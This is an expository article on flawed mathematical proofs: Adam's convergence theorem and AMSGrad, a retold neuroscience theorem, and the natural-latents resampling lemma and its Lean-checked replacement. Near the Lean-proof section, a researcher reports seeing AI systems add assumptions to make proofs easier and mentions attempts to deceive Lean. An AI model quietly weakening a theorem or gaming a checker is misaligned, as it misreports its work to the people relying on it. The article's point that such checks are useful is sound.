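Adam is the algorithm that most developers use to train neural networks. A single paper gave a counterexample to Adam's convergence theorem and identified the faulty step in the proof.

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to lower a *loss*, which measures the network's errors on a batch of training examples. The *gradient* is the slope of the loss in each parameter. Plain gradient descent moves every parameter downhill by its slope times a step size α. In Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), the move depends on two running averages instead. For one parameter x with gradient gₜ at step t, they are

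- mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ, an average of recent gradients, and
- vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ², an average of their squares,

and the parameter moves to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜmₜ/√vₜ.

The closer β₁ and β₂ are to 1, the further back the averages reach. The usual defaults are 0.9 and 0.999. Because of the division by √vₜ, multiplying all the gradients by ten leaves the moves unchanged, so one step size can suit parameters with very different slopes. The full algorithm also adds a tiny constant ε to the denominator and corrects for the averages starting at zero, but neither detail repairs the proof.

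### The claimed regret bound

Kingma and Ba analysed Adam as a repeated game. At each step t the algorithm picks a point xₜ and only then learns the loss function fₜ, which may be any convex function (one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points). Its *regret* after T steps is

R(T) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_T(x_T) − min over x of [f₁(x) + … + f_T(x)],

the extra loss compared with the best single point in hindsight. If R(T)/T tends to 0, the algorithm does as well in the long run as that best point.

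The convergence theorem for Adam assumes that the gradients are bounded, that the points Adam visits stay within some distance D of each other, and that β₁² < √β₂. The step size shrinks as αₜ = α/√t, and β₁ decays towards zero. The theorem concludes that the regret R(T) grows no faster than √T, so the average regret R(T)/T approaches zero.

### Tracing the proof to one sum

The faulty step is easiest to see with one parameter and β₁ = 0, so that mₜ is just gₜ. Let x* be the best fixed point. Since fₜ is convex, the regret at step t is at most gₜ(xₜ − x*). To bound this, subtract x* from both sides of the update, square, and solve for the product:

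gₜ(xₜ − x*) = (√vₜ/2αₜ)[(xₜ − x*)² − (xₜ₊₁ − x*)²] + αₜgₜ²/(2√vₜ).

Now add these up over all steps. The last terms contribute on the order of √T. In the rest, each squared distance (xₜ − x*)² occurs twice, once with the factor √vₜ/2αₜ and once, from the step before, with −√vₜ₋₁/2αₜ₋₁. Apart from the two ends, this leaves half the sum of

(xₜ − x*)² × (√vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁).

Kingma and Ba replace every squared distance by its upper bound D². The sum then telescopes, because each √vₜ/αₜ cancels against the next term, leaving only D²√v/2α at the final step. Since 1/αₜ grows like √t, this term is also of order √T.

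But replacing a number with a larger one makes a product larger only if the other factor is not negative. Where √vₜ/αₜ has decreased since the previous step, the other factor is negative, so substituting D² makes the term smaller and the result is no longer an upper bound. The proof therefore has a hidden assumption that √vₜ/αₜ never decreases. The shrinking step size raises this ratio, but vₜ is a running average and falls whenever the new gradient is small compared with recent ones.

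Reddi, Kale and Kumar singled out this difference in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018) and named it Γ. Gradient descent has no v, so the ratio is 1/αₜ, which only grows. In AdaGrad, an older method, vₜ is the plain average of all past squared gradients, so √vₜ/αₜ is proportional to the square root of their sum, which can't fall either. The argument is valid for both methods but fails when the plain average is replaced by a running average that gives older gradients less weight.

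### A counterexample with three slopes

A theorem can be true even if its proof contains a false step, so Reddi and colleagues also built a case in which Adam fails. The points lie between −1 and 1, and the losses repeat every three steps as Cx, −x, −x, with C above 2. Each cycle adds up to (C − 2)x, so the best constant choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²).

Take C = 3, which makes β₂ = 0.1. Within a few steps v settles into a cycle of its own. With a constant step size of 1 and no boundary, the moves are:

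| Gradient | v | √v | Move of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

Each cycle moves x down by about 1.05 and up by about 1.73, a net move away from the optimum. Gradient descent would move it down by 3 and up by 2. Adam divides the one large, informative gradient by a √v that the same gradient has just increased. By the time the small gradients arrive, the large gradient's contribution to v has mostly decayed. The third column is the quantity from the proof, and it falls twice in every cycle.

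With the shrinking step size αₜ = α/√t and the boundary back in place, x returns to 1 after every cycle. To prove this, Reddi and colleagues compare the moves. When the gradient is C, v is at least (1 − β₂)C², so the downward move is at most αₜ/√(1 − β₂). At the next two steps v is at most β₂C² + (1 − β₂), which for their choice of β₂ equals 2(1 − β₂). At an unchanging step size the two upward moves would therefore beat the downward one by a factor of at least √2, which leaves room for the shrinkage of αₜ within the cycle. (The inequality they use for this shrinkage is false in the very first cycle, where it would require 1/√2 + 1/√3 to be at least √2. Working out the moves directly shows that x gets back to 1 there too.)

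Adam's regret is at least 2C − 4 per cycle. For C = 3, that is at least 2 per cycle, or 2/3 per step, so the average regret does not shrink to zero. The gradients never exceed 3 in magnitude, no two points are more than 2 apart, and β₁ = 0 satisfies the remaining conditions, so the example is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

Kingma and Ba's algorithm does not confine x to an interval. Reddi and colleagues add a projection, which moves any point that leaves the interval back to the nearer end. Without it, x would drift upwards forever, the distances would have no bound D, and the theorem would not apply. The projection does not invalidate any other step of the proof, because it never moves a point further from x*.

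### Two faulty lemmas that mattered less

Reddi and colleagues also report problems in two supporting lemmas, numbered 10.3 and 10.4. The first bounds the sum of |gₜ|/√t by 2G times the square root of the sum of gₜ², where G is the size of the largest gradient. This bound cannot hold in general, because halving all the gradients halves the left side and quarters the right. Gradients of size 1/√t violate it from T = 31 onwards, when the left side is 4.03 and the right side is 4.01. The error is in the last line of the induction, which drops a factor of 2 from one term. With the factor restored, the step requires gₜ² to be at least |gₜ|, so every nonzero gradient must have size 1 or more. The bound stated in the second lemma differs from the one in the last line of its proof.

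Both errors can be repaired. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a correct version of the first lemma with a factor of √(1 + log T) in place of 2G, and a cruder estimate still gives regret of order √T. In Lakatos's terms, the gradients 1/√t are a local counterexample and the three slopes are a global one.

### AMSGrad enforces the missing condition

The repair by Reddi and colleagues, AMSGrad, changes one line. It keeps the largest v seen so far,

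v̂ₜ = max(v̂ₜ₋₁, vₜ),

and divides by √v̂ₜ. Now √v̂ₜ/αₜ cannot fall, whatever the gradients are, and the sum telescopes. In the example with C = 3, v̂ stays at 8.21, so the upward moves are only 0.35 each. The cycle goes down by 1.05 and up by 0.70, towards −1.

When β₁ is above zero, the factor in the sum is √v̂ₜ/(αₜ(1 − β₁)), which can fall if β₁ decreases from one step to the next, even though v̂ does not. Reddi and colleagues bound this change separately, with a term that stays small if β₁ decays fast enough. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) proposes another variant, AdamX, for arbitrary schedules of β₁. It rescales the old maximum just enough to keep the whole factor from falling.

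In practice, people hold β₁ constant. *A new regret analysis for Adam-type algorithms* (2020) gives what it describes as the first optimal regret bounds for methods like AMSGrad with a constant β₁. So the earlier proofs assumed that β₁ decays, but the bounds can be proved without that assumption.

Reddi and colleagues first tested AMSGrad on an artificial problem whose slope is 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, using β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Adam moved to 1, the worst point, while AMSGrad moved to −1, the best point. With logistic regression on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, AMSGrad reached lower training and test loss than Adam. It also did considerably better than Adam with a small image network on the CIFAR-10 dataset. They called this study preliminary.

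It did not displace Adam, which still appears to be the more widely used of the two, according to Heilman and Mohanty (2026) in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They list the settings used to train four well-known language models (BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3) with Adam or its close variant AdamW. All four settings fall in the range β₁ < √β₂, for which Reddi and colleagues had proved that a bad problem exists.

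### Choosing the problem before the settings

Adam works well in practice at settings for which it provably fails on some problems. To explain this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues proved that for every β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂ there is a problem on which Adam fails, so their problem is chosen after the settings. Someone training a network has the problem first and picks β₁ and β₂ for it. Changing the order changes the statement, as with Cauchy's "for every" and "there is".

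The three slopes show this on a small scale. With C = 3 and β₁ = 0 fixed, raising β₂ makes v average over more past slopes, so its three values move closer together. At β₂ ≈ 0.47 the drift changes direction. At the default of 0.999, v stays close to 11/3 throughout, each cycle moves x down by about 1.57 and up by about 1.04, and Adam finds the optimum. Yet v still falls slightly twice in every cycle, and after about 1,400 steps these falls outweigh the shrinking of αₜ, so √vₜ/αₜ falls too. The proof uses the condition that √vₜ/αₜ never decreases, but Adam can succeed on a given problem without it. Reddi and colleagues note that their analysis would still hold if violations were neither too large nor too frequent.

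Zhang and colleagues fix a class of problems in advance. Each loss is an average over n batches of data, its gradients change at a limited rate, and the squared gradients of the batches add up to at most D₁ times the squared overall gradient, plus a constant D₀. They prove that, for every such class, Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ < √β₂. They do not assume that gradients are bounded. Because the losses need not be convex, "converges" has a weaker meaning here than in the regret bound. The smallest gradient during the run tends to zero if D₀ = 0, and otherwise falls only to a certain level.

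They also prove a negative result with the choices in the same order. Within a fixed class with n batches, there is a problem on which Adam diverges to infinity for a whole region of small β₂. The region grows with n and covers the entire range of settings as n tends to infinity, which recovers the result of Reddi and colleagues. The convergence result therefore needs the condition that β₂ is large enough.

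The threshold on β₂ determines how much of Adam's success this result explains. The extended version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵, where n is the number of batches. If the constant is around 1, a dataset of 100 batches needs a β₂ within about 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. Language-model developers use 0.95 with far more batches. The threshold is sufficient, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it is tight. As it stands, though, the theorem shows that good settings exist but does not show that the usual ones are among them.

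In experiments closer to practice, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. Large β₂ worked for almost every β₁. When both were small, the loss was about 1.4 times higher, whereas the error on a convex function adapted from the counterexample was 70 times higher. The theory also predicts that smaller batches need a larger β₂, because a fixed dataset is then split into more batches. Results reprinted in the 2026 version agree with this prediction. For a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64, 0.99 at 1,024 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above.

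Reddi and colleagues anticipated this reply. They conceded that settings chosen for the problem could avoid the failure, but argued that each parameter would typically need its own, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive method. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the same pair of values works for all the parameters.

### Adam's theory in 2025 and 2026

The negative result of Reddi and colleagues needed a C that grows without limit as β₁ or β₂ approaches 1. It also required β₁ < √β₂, and they wrote that Kingma and Ba assume this too. Kingma and Ba's actual condition, β₁² < √β₂, is weaker and allows, for example, β₁ = 0.9 with β₂ = 0.7. Heilman and Mohanty removed both restrictions in July 2026. They showed that for every β₁ and β₂ below 1, there is a C between 2 and 3 for which Adam fails on the three-slope problem from any starting point.

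Their proof is short. At C = 2 the three gradients add up to zero, and once the averages have settled, the three values of m also add up to zero. The only positive value of m comes at the step where v is largest, so dividing by √v shrinks it more than it shrinks the two negative values. The net movement is therefore upwards. It varies continuously with C, so it is still upwards for C slightly above 2, where the optimum is at −1. Much the same argument covers AdamW and several other variants, including Muon, a newer method that has no v. For Adam, the result also holds when the gradients are drawn at random instead of in a fixed order.

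The word "slightly" matters, though, because at the default settings their formulas put the turning point at C ≈ 2.00005, and for C below that the average regret is less than 0.00004 per step, compared with 2/3 for the original three slopes at β₂ = 0.1. Adam fails on such a problem, but by too little for anyone training a network to notice. The existence of a counterexample with bounded gradients for every setting is therefore consistent with Adam's good record at large β₂.

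Heilman and Mohanty also checked Zhang and colleagues' newest divergence example, which is meant to cover all settings. They found that its functions have jumps unless one constant equals 1, and that a condition in the proof seems to exclude some values of β₁ and β₂. They consider these problems fixable and suggest a replacement.

Several groups have published new convergence proofs since 2022, and Zhang and colleagues compare their assumptions. Some proofs assume bounded gradients, which rules out the kind of divergence at issue. Some give bounds proportional to 1/ε, which multiplies the bound by a hundred million at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. Others let β₁ and β₂ depend on the planned number of training steps, which practitioners rarely do. Zhang and colleagues avoid all three, but their proof requires a very large β₂.

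One can also keep Adam and its settings but prove a different conclusion. *How to Set β₁, β₂ in Adam* (2025) bounds a *discounted* regret, in which the weight of each past loss is multiplied by β₁ at every step. Adam satisfies such a bound whenever β₁ ≤ √β₂. For a fixed sequence of gradients, the bound is best at β₂ = β₁², which is 0.81 when β₁ = 0.9. People usually set β₂ much higher, so this theory doesn't explain the usual settings either.

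Later work has repeated the original claim. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restated it as a theorem that Kingma and Ba had proved, which was reasonable because no one had yet published the flaw. But *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, still gives Adam a regret of order √T. The proof fails because Adam's learning rate for each parameter doesn't decrease steadily, which the notes give as the reason people often prefer Adam to AdaGrad.

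### A boundedness condition lost in retelling

Kingma and Ba never stated the condition that their proof needed. An assumption can also be stated in the original theorem but left out when others quote it. Yang describes such a case from neuroscience in *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*.

Neuroscientists use *actor-critic* learning to model how an animal's brain works out which earlier actions earned a reward. One component (the actor) chooses actions, another (the critic) predicts rewards, and both adjust when a prediction is wrong. To argue that such learning converges, neuroscientists cite mathematical theorems, but they rarely recheck them in the form in which they use them. Yang shows that one widely cited theorem is false as commonly retold, because the retelling omits a boundedness assumption without which the learning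 can diverge. The requirement that Adam's points stay within a distance D of each other is a similar condition. It is easy to leave out because it reads like a technicality, and it concerns the algorithm's behavior, which nobody can simply choose in advance.

Yang's system, Kairos, uses several AI agents to test a scientific claim against a formal proof, randomized tests and a simulation of neurons. For the corrected theorem and its surroundings, the Lean results are:

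| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Theorems proved with no gaps | 12 |
| Theorems that rest on declared axioms | 2 |
| Counterexamples to the retold version | 3 |

"No gaps" means that the proofs never use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof. The axioms here concern stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that learn from noisy measurements, and Yang reports that a companion library proves them. Anyone who relies on those two theorems should therefore check that the library proves the same statements. Applying the corrected theorem to an animal's learning also requires explaining why the boundedness condition holds in the model.

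## Natural latents: a false step in an alignment theorem and its machine-checked replacement

In August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, published a proof that relied on a false lemma, although the theorem itself was true. Two months later Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood refuted the lemma with a counterexample and found the faulty step in its proof. In August 2026 Lorell announced a different proof of the theorem. He had produced it with language models, and Lean accepts it.

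### Concepts that translate

Someone who gives an AI system a goal has to state it in human concepts, and the goal works as intended only if the system has corresponding concepts. It may not, because two models can make the same predictions about everything observable and still have very different internal parts, as the philosopher W. V. Quine stressed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what would guarantee that one model's concepts can be translated into another's.

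The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable quantities, X and Y. Each agent explains the connection between X and Y with a *latent variable*, a quantity in the agent's model that nobody observes directly. The latent must satisfy *mediation*, which means that X gives no further information about Y to anyone who knows the latent. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. She can be sure if Λ also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X alone determines Λ and so does Y alone.

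A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Either of two distant portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide no further information about those in the other.

The guarantee holds because Bob's latent must contain everything that X and Y have in common, and Λ is something they have in common. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob may use either X or Y as his latent, since each trivially mediates between X and Y. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of X and also of Y.

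### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the error with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

This is 0 if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It measures how badly forecasts based on Q do when the outcomes follow P. An outcome that is fairly common under P and almost impossible under Q adds a lot, while one that is rare under P adds little, even if Q makes it likely. KL divergence is not a distance, because swapping P and Q changes it and it violates the triangle inequality, meaning that the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R can add up to less than the divergence from P to R.

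The redundancy error for Y is

D(P[X,Y,Λ] ‖ P[X,Y]·P[Λ|Y]),

where P[Λ|Y] is the distribution of Λ given Y. It is the cost of predicting Λ from Y alone when both observables are available, and it is zero if X adds nothing to what Y reveals about Λ. The error for X is the same with X and Y swapped. The mediation error compares P with a distribution in which X and Y are independent given Λ. If all three errors are at most ε, then Λ is a *stochastic* natural latent to within ε.

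Stochastic redundancy is weaker than the redundancy that Alice needs, because Y can reveal as much about Λ as both observables together and still leave Λ uncertain. A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and a person who gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know it exactly. The exact temperature is therefore only a stochastic natural latent, whereas whether it is above the threshold is a *deterministic* one, since either observation settles it.

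For a deterministic natural latent, the redundancy errors are the entropies H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), which measure how uncertain Λ remains after one has observed X or Y. These errors do give Alice her guarantee. If M is Bob's latent and I(X;Y|M) its mediation error, then

H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y),

so with all errors at most ε, Bob's latent determines hers up to an uncertainty of 3ε. Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, but give a less satisfying guarantee.

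Discarding detail can often turn a stochastic latent into a deterministic one. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of a die's bias, which can be estimated from either of two batches of 1,000 rolls to reasonable precision, though not exactly. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one whose errors are at most a modest multiple of the stochastic latent's.

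### The resampling theorem

They found a proof themselves in August 2025. It starts by *resampling* the latent, which means discarding the value of Λ and drawing a new value Λ′ from P[Λ|Y]. Λ′ depends on Y alone, so the redundancy error for Y is exactly zero. Next, from all latents at least as good as Λ′, the proof picks one in which no error can be reduced without increasing another. It then merges values of this latent until the latent is a function of the observables, without increasing any error. The merging relies on one redundancy error being exactly zero, and Wentworth called the resampling step "load bearing" in a comment.

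Resampling helps only if it does not make the other errors much worse. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) contains the theorem that was supposed to ensure this. Suppose both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, and every combination of values of X, Y and Λ has a positive probability. Then the redundancy error of Λ′ for X satisfies

D(P[X,Y,Λ′] ‖ P[X,Y]·P[Λ′|X]) ≤ 9ε.

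This is plausible because drawing Λ again from Y should change little if X and Y give nearly the same information about Λ. The proof has three steps.

Step 1 scales the errors down by replacing Λ with a variable Γ that equals Λ with probability s and otherwise takes one fixed extra value. This multiplies every KL error in the theorem by exactly s, before and after resampling. Any counterexample to the theorem would therefore yield others with arbitrarily small errors in the same ratio, so it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.

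Step 2 replaces each small KL divergence with 2 Σ(√P − √Q)², twice the *squared Hellinger distance*. The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the point with coordinates √P(x) and the point with coordinates √Q(x).

Step 3 applies the triangle inequality to the path from P[Λ|Y] to P[Λ|X,Y], then to P[Λ|X], and finally to P[Λ′|X]. Each leg has an average length of at most √(ε/2). This holds for the first two legs by assumption, and for the third because averaging two sets of distributions with the same weights cannot increase the average squared distance between them. The whole path therefore has an average length of at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

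Wentworth and Lorell wrote in a footnote to step 1 that they needed positive probabilities only there, to keep the KL divergences finite, and that the assumption could probably be dropped. But they also used it in step 2, where they justified the approximation by saying that KL divergence is smooth "for strictly positive distributions, which we have assumed". The proof failed at step 2, which can fail even when all the probabilities are positive.

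### The ratio that scaling leaves alone

Write δ for √P − √Q and u for 1 − √(Q/P). Expanding the logarithm gives

D(P‖Q) = 2 Σδ² + ⅔ Σδ²u + ½ Σδ²u² + …

Step 2 keeps only the first term, which is justified if u is close to 0, meaning Q/P is close to 1, for the outcomes that contribute. But step 1 multiplies P and Q by the same s for every outcome except the extra value, so Q/P doesn't change. Step 1 therefore makes the errors tiny without improving the approximation.

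Gillen and Harwood showed this with two outcomes, taking P(0) = zp and Q(0) = zq and letting z shrink. With p = 100 and q = 1, the numbers are:

| z | KL divergence | Twice squared Hellinger distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.167 | 2.19 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0362 | 0.0162 | 2.23 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000362 | 0.000162 | 2.23 |

Step 2 requires the last column to approach 1. For small z it actually approaches

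(r ln r − r + 1) / (2(√r − 1)²), where r = p/q.

This is 1.02 for r = 1.1, 1.50 for r = 10 and 6.42 for r = 1,000,000, and it grows without limit as r increases. So a larger constant in front of the Hellinger distance would not repair the step.

For any fixed P, the approximation becomes exact as Q approaches P. But in the proof P changes along with Q, so the approximation would have to be equally good for every P, much as Cauchy's proof needed a single index that worked for every x. Step 1 is correct by itself, though Gillen had commented under the post in August that it felt "like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious of it".

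### A coin and its faulty copy

A coin toss and an almost perfect copy of it are enough to refute the theorem itself. Let X be a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The copy, Y, equals X, except that when X is 0, Y is 1 with probability t, say one in a million. A third variable, Λ, is 0 when X is 0 and is set to 0 or 1 by a second fair coin toss when X is 1.

The redundancy error for X is zero because Λ depends only on X and the second coin. The error for Y, which is ε, is about (t/2) ln 2, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, because Y is misleading only when the copy is faulty.

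Now draw Λ′ from Y. Whenever Y is 1, Λ′ is 1 about half the time, even if the copy is faulty and X is 0. Someone who sees only that X is 0 would give Λ′ = 1 a probability of t/2, or one in two million. In the faulty cases its actual probability is ½, a million times higher, and KL divergence charges for the logarithm of that factor. The redundancy error for X is now 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 10.2 times ε and so above the bound of 9ε. A rarer fault makes the ratio worse:

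| Probability t of a faulty copy | New error divided by ε |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 15.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 20.2 |

The theorem would still be false with any other constant in place of 9. Some combinations of values in this example have probability zero, which the theorem does not allow, but we can give them positive probabilities small enough to change the errors as little as we like.

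The example also suggests the missing assumption: the probabilities P(y|x) must stay above a common positive limit, whereas positivity only keeps each of them above zero. Suppose that P(y|x) ≥ 1/M for some fixed M whenever x and y can occur together. Then P[Λ′|Y] is at most M times P[Λ′|X], and most of the original proof works. The squared Hellinger distance is at most the KL divergence, step 3 multiplies it by at most 9, and the formula above with r = M bounds the factor from converting back to KL. For M = 100, this gives a bound of 2 × 9 × 2.23ε, or about 40ε.

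### Mistaking the counterexample for a bug

Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, write that they had planned to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell's proof closed it just before they began. They decided instead to work through the proof and try to lower the bound. They found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

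They found the counterexample before they found the false step. They were looking for numerical support for a tighter bound when their search returned a case with a ratio above 10. They had read the proof carefully and believed every step, so they suspected their program. One of them was sure it was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it. The counterexample held up when they recomputed it with sympy, which can compute to any number of digits. They then discovered that sympy had a bug that sometimes lost precision, so they moved to Mathematica.

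Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own searches, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. The plots in their post seemed to show that the true constant was below 9. The largest ratio they saw was about 4, and they expected to reach a bound of 4ε by removing one leg of the path in step 3. But they read that ratio off at a total error of about 0.005, where the coin example has a ratio of only about 3.3. The coin example's ratio reaches 5.2 at an error of 0.00035, which is too small to make out on such a plot.

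They first replied to Gillen and Harwood that the flaw might not be fatal, because the whole expansion is multiplied by P and so the third-order term still goes to zero. It does, but the second-order term goes to zero just as fast, since both are proportional to z in the two-outcome example. They withdrew the objection after going through the code and the algebra. With probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, they made the violation far larger, and the ratio soon turned out to have no upper limit, even when the mediation error is counted as well. They then thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

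The damage was more limited than that. By then Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten their main paper around deterministic latents, and the post that introduced it mentions the supposed proof as background. Alice's guarantee applies to any latent that satisfies the deterministic conditions, so it does not depend on that proof. But Wentworth and Lorell had lost the assurance that such a latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

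### A repair with a different divergence

At the end of October 2025 Lorell published a version of the resampling theorem that is correct. It measures errors with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares both distributions with their average:

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖A) + ½ D(Q‖A), where A = (P + Q)/2.

Neither P nor Q can be more than twice A, so no logarithm in this formula exceeds ln 2. Therefore, an outcome that is common under one distribution and nearly impossible under the other adds only a limited amount.

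The square root of JS is also a true distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Lorell could therefore use the path of step 3 directly, with no need to scale the errors down or approximate them. Write e_X and e_Y for the two redundancy errors of Λ and e_M for its mediation error, all measured with JS. Resampling from Y brings the error for Y to zero, and the other two become at most

(2√e_Y + √e_X)² and (2√e_Y + √e_M)².

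If all three original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the figure in the original theorem. The metric property makes step 2 unnecessary. Squared Hellinger distance would also have worked for redundancy, because step 3 is correct and proves a bound of nine times the error in that measure. In the coin example, resampling multiplies the error by about 1.85 in squared Hellinger distance and about 1.8 in JS, and both factors hardly change as t shrinks.

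Lorell was not sure that JS was the right measure. KL divergence is the measure that becomes the entropies H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) when the latent is deterministic, and Wentworth and Lorell had used it in nearly all their earlier work.

They also proved a weaker statement in KL, after some discussion with a language model. The construction starts from P, predicts Λ from one observable only, and then does the same to the result with the other observable. The KL divergence from P to the final distribution is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. In the coin example, this divergence is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than ε. It averages over the original distribution, in which Λ is never 1 when the copy is faulty, whereas the false theorem averages over the resampled distribution, in which Λ′ is 1 in half of those cases.

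### Evidence without a proof

The larger theorem was a conjecture again. Gillen and Harwood tried for months to prove or refute it. By January 2026, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one in the cases they had found. That ratio came from observables with two values each. With three values each, where their optimizer often got stuck, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. They had almost completed a proof for two-valued observables that take both values equally often, but they had yet to show that the stochastic latent they had found was the best overall, not just better than those close to it.

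One of their approaches used three deterministic latents that are always available. A latent with only one value has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X;Y), the information that X and Y share. A latent that copies X has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is H(X|Y). Likewise, the only error of a latent that copies Y is H(Y|X). The best of these latents has a total error equal to the smallest of the three numbers. If the total error of a stochastic latent could never fall below some fixed fraction of that number, the conjecture would follow.

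A comment under their post ruled this out. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that agree in the first k bits and are independent in the rest. The shared half is an exact natural latent, yet I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits. So the three simple latents are not always close to the best one, and a general proof has to allow for latents that keep only some of the detail. Gillen and Harwood ended without a promising approach, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

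### The Lean proof

The replacement took seven months. Lorell spent about a month trying out ways to have language models write and check proofs in Lean. On 11 August 2026 he announced a proof that there is a constant C such that, whenever X and Y take finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent. His proof gave C = 1771.

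The new theorem is in one respect stronger than the one Wentworth and Lorell aimed for, because it compares the sums of the errors and not just their upper limits. It also shows that the larger theorem does not need the resampling theorem, which the 2025 proof used. Wentworth's "load bearing" had left that question open. The resampling theorem is false in KL divergence for every constant, so no valid proof could have relied on it.

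Lorell did not write the proof out in prose because he found it too ugly. Readers could check the formal statement and its definitions, but had to rely on Lean to check the argument. One researcher could compare the statement with his own, because he had formalized the same conjecture without AI before the announcement. A little extra code was enough to derive his version from Lorell's files. He also ran the result through a stricter checker that guards against attempts to deceive Lean, so he did not have to trust anything an AI had written. He had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier.

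An extension of the theorem shows that such checks are useful. Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observables, read the formal definitions and was satisfied with them. He then noticed that his theorem was about latents recoverable from all but one of the observables, whereas he had meant latents recoverable from any single observable. The two conditions are the same when there are only two observables, so the original case would not have revealed the mistake. He later proved bounds for both conditions and for all those in between.

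### Between 2 and 7

A constant of 1771 is of little practical use, and Gillen and Harwood's searches suggested that the true value was far smaller. Contributors quickly lowered the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, partly with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The file with the 698 bound correctly proved a key inequality with that constant, but for a while the main theorem in the same library still stated 1771.

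The latest general bound is below 7. It has a single Lean proof, rewritten from start to finish, and a "blueprint" that outlines the argument for human readers. If the observables have only two values, a constant of 2 is enough, and this case has a proof in ordinary prose as well as in Lean.

The lower bound has also risen. Lorell had expected the best constant to be about 1.838, which kept appearing in his tests and was close to Gillen and Harwood's number. Others then found distributions that require a constant of at least 1.948 and 1.96, and later one, built on a circle of 30 points, that requires more than 2. This last result rests on a computer calculation with exact fractions and guaranteed error limits, not on a Lean proof. The extensive searches with two and three values had put the constant too low, as the plots for the resampling theorem had.

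### A stronger version that fails

Because the errors are added up, a deterministic latent may have a higher mediation error than the stochastic latent if its redundancy errors are low enough to compensate. One contributor wanted a stricter theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error may not exceed the stochastic one's and its redundancy error is still at most a constant multiple, but Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample.

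Let X be a fair coin and let Y differ from X with probability q. The stochastic latent is a copy of X with probability λ and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is (1 − λ)·I(X;Y), and its redundancy error is λ·h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability q. A constant latent has mediation error I(X;Y), which is just over the cap, so the deterministic latent must take at least two values.

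Any such latent has a redundancy error of at least h(q). If the four combinations of X and Y are arranged in a square so that neighbours share the value of X or of Y, a non-constant latent changes value at least twice on the way round, and each change adds h(q)/2 to the error. The deterministic latent's redundancy error is therefore at least 1/λ times the stochastic one's. With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the errors are 0.325 and 0.00325, a factor of 100, and the factor grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

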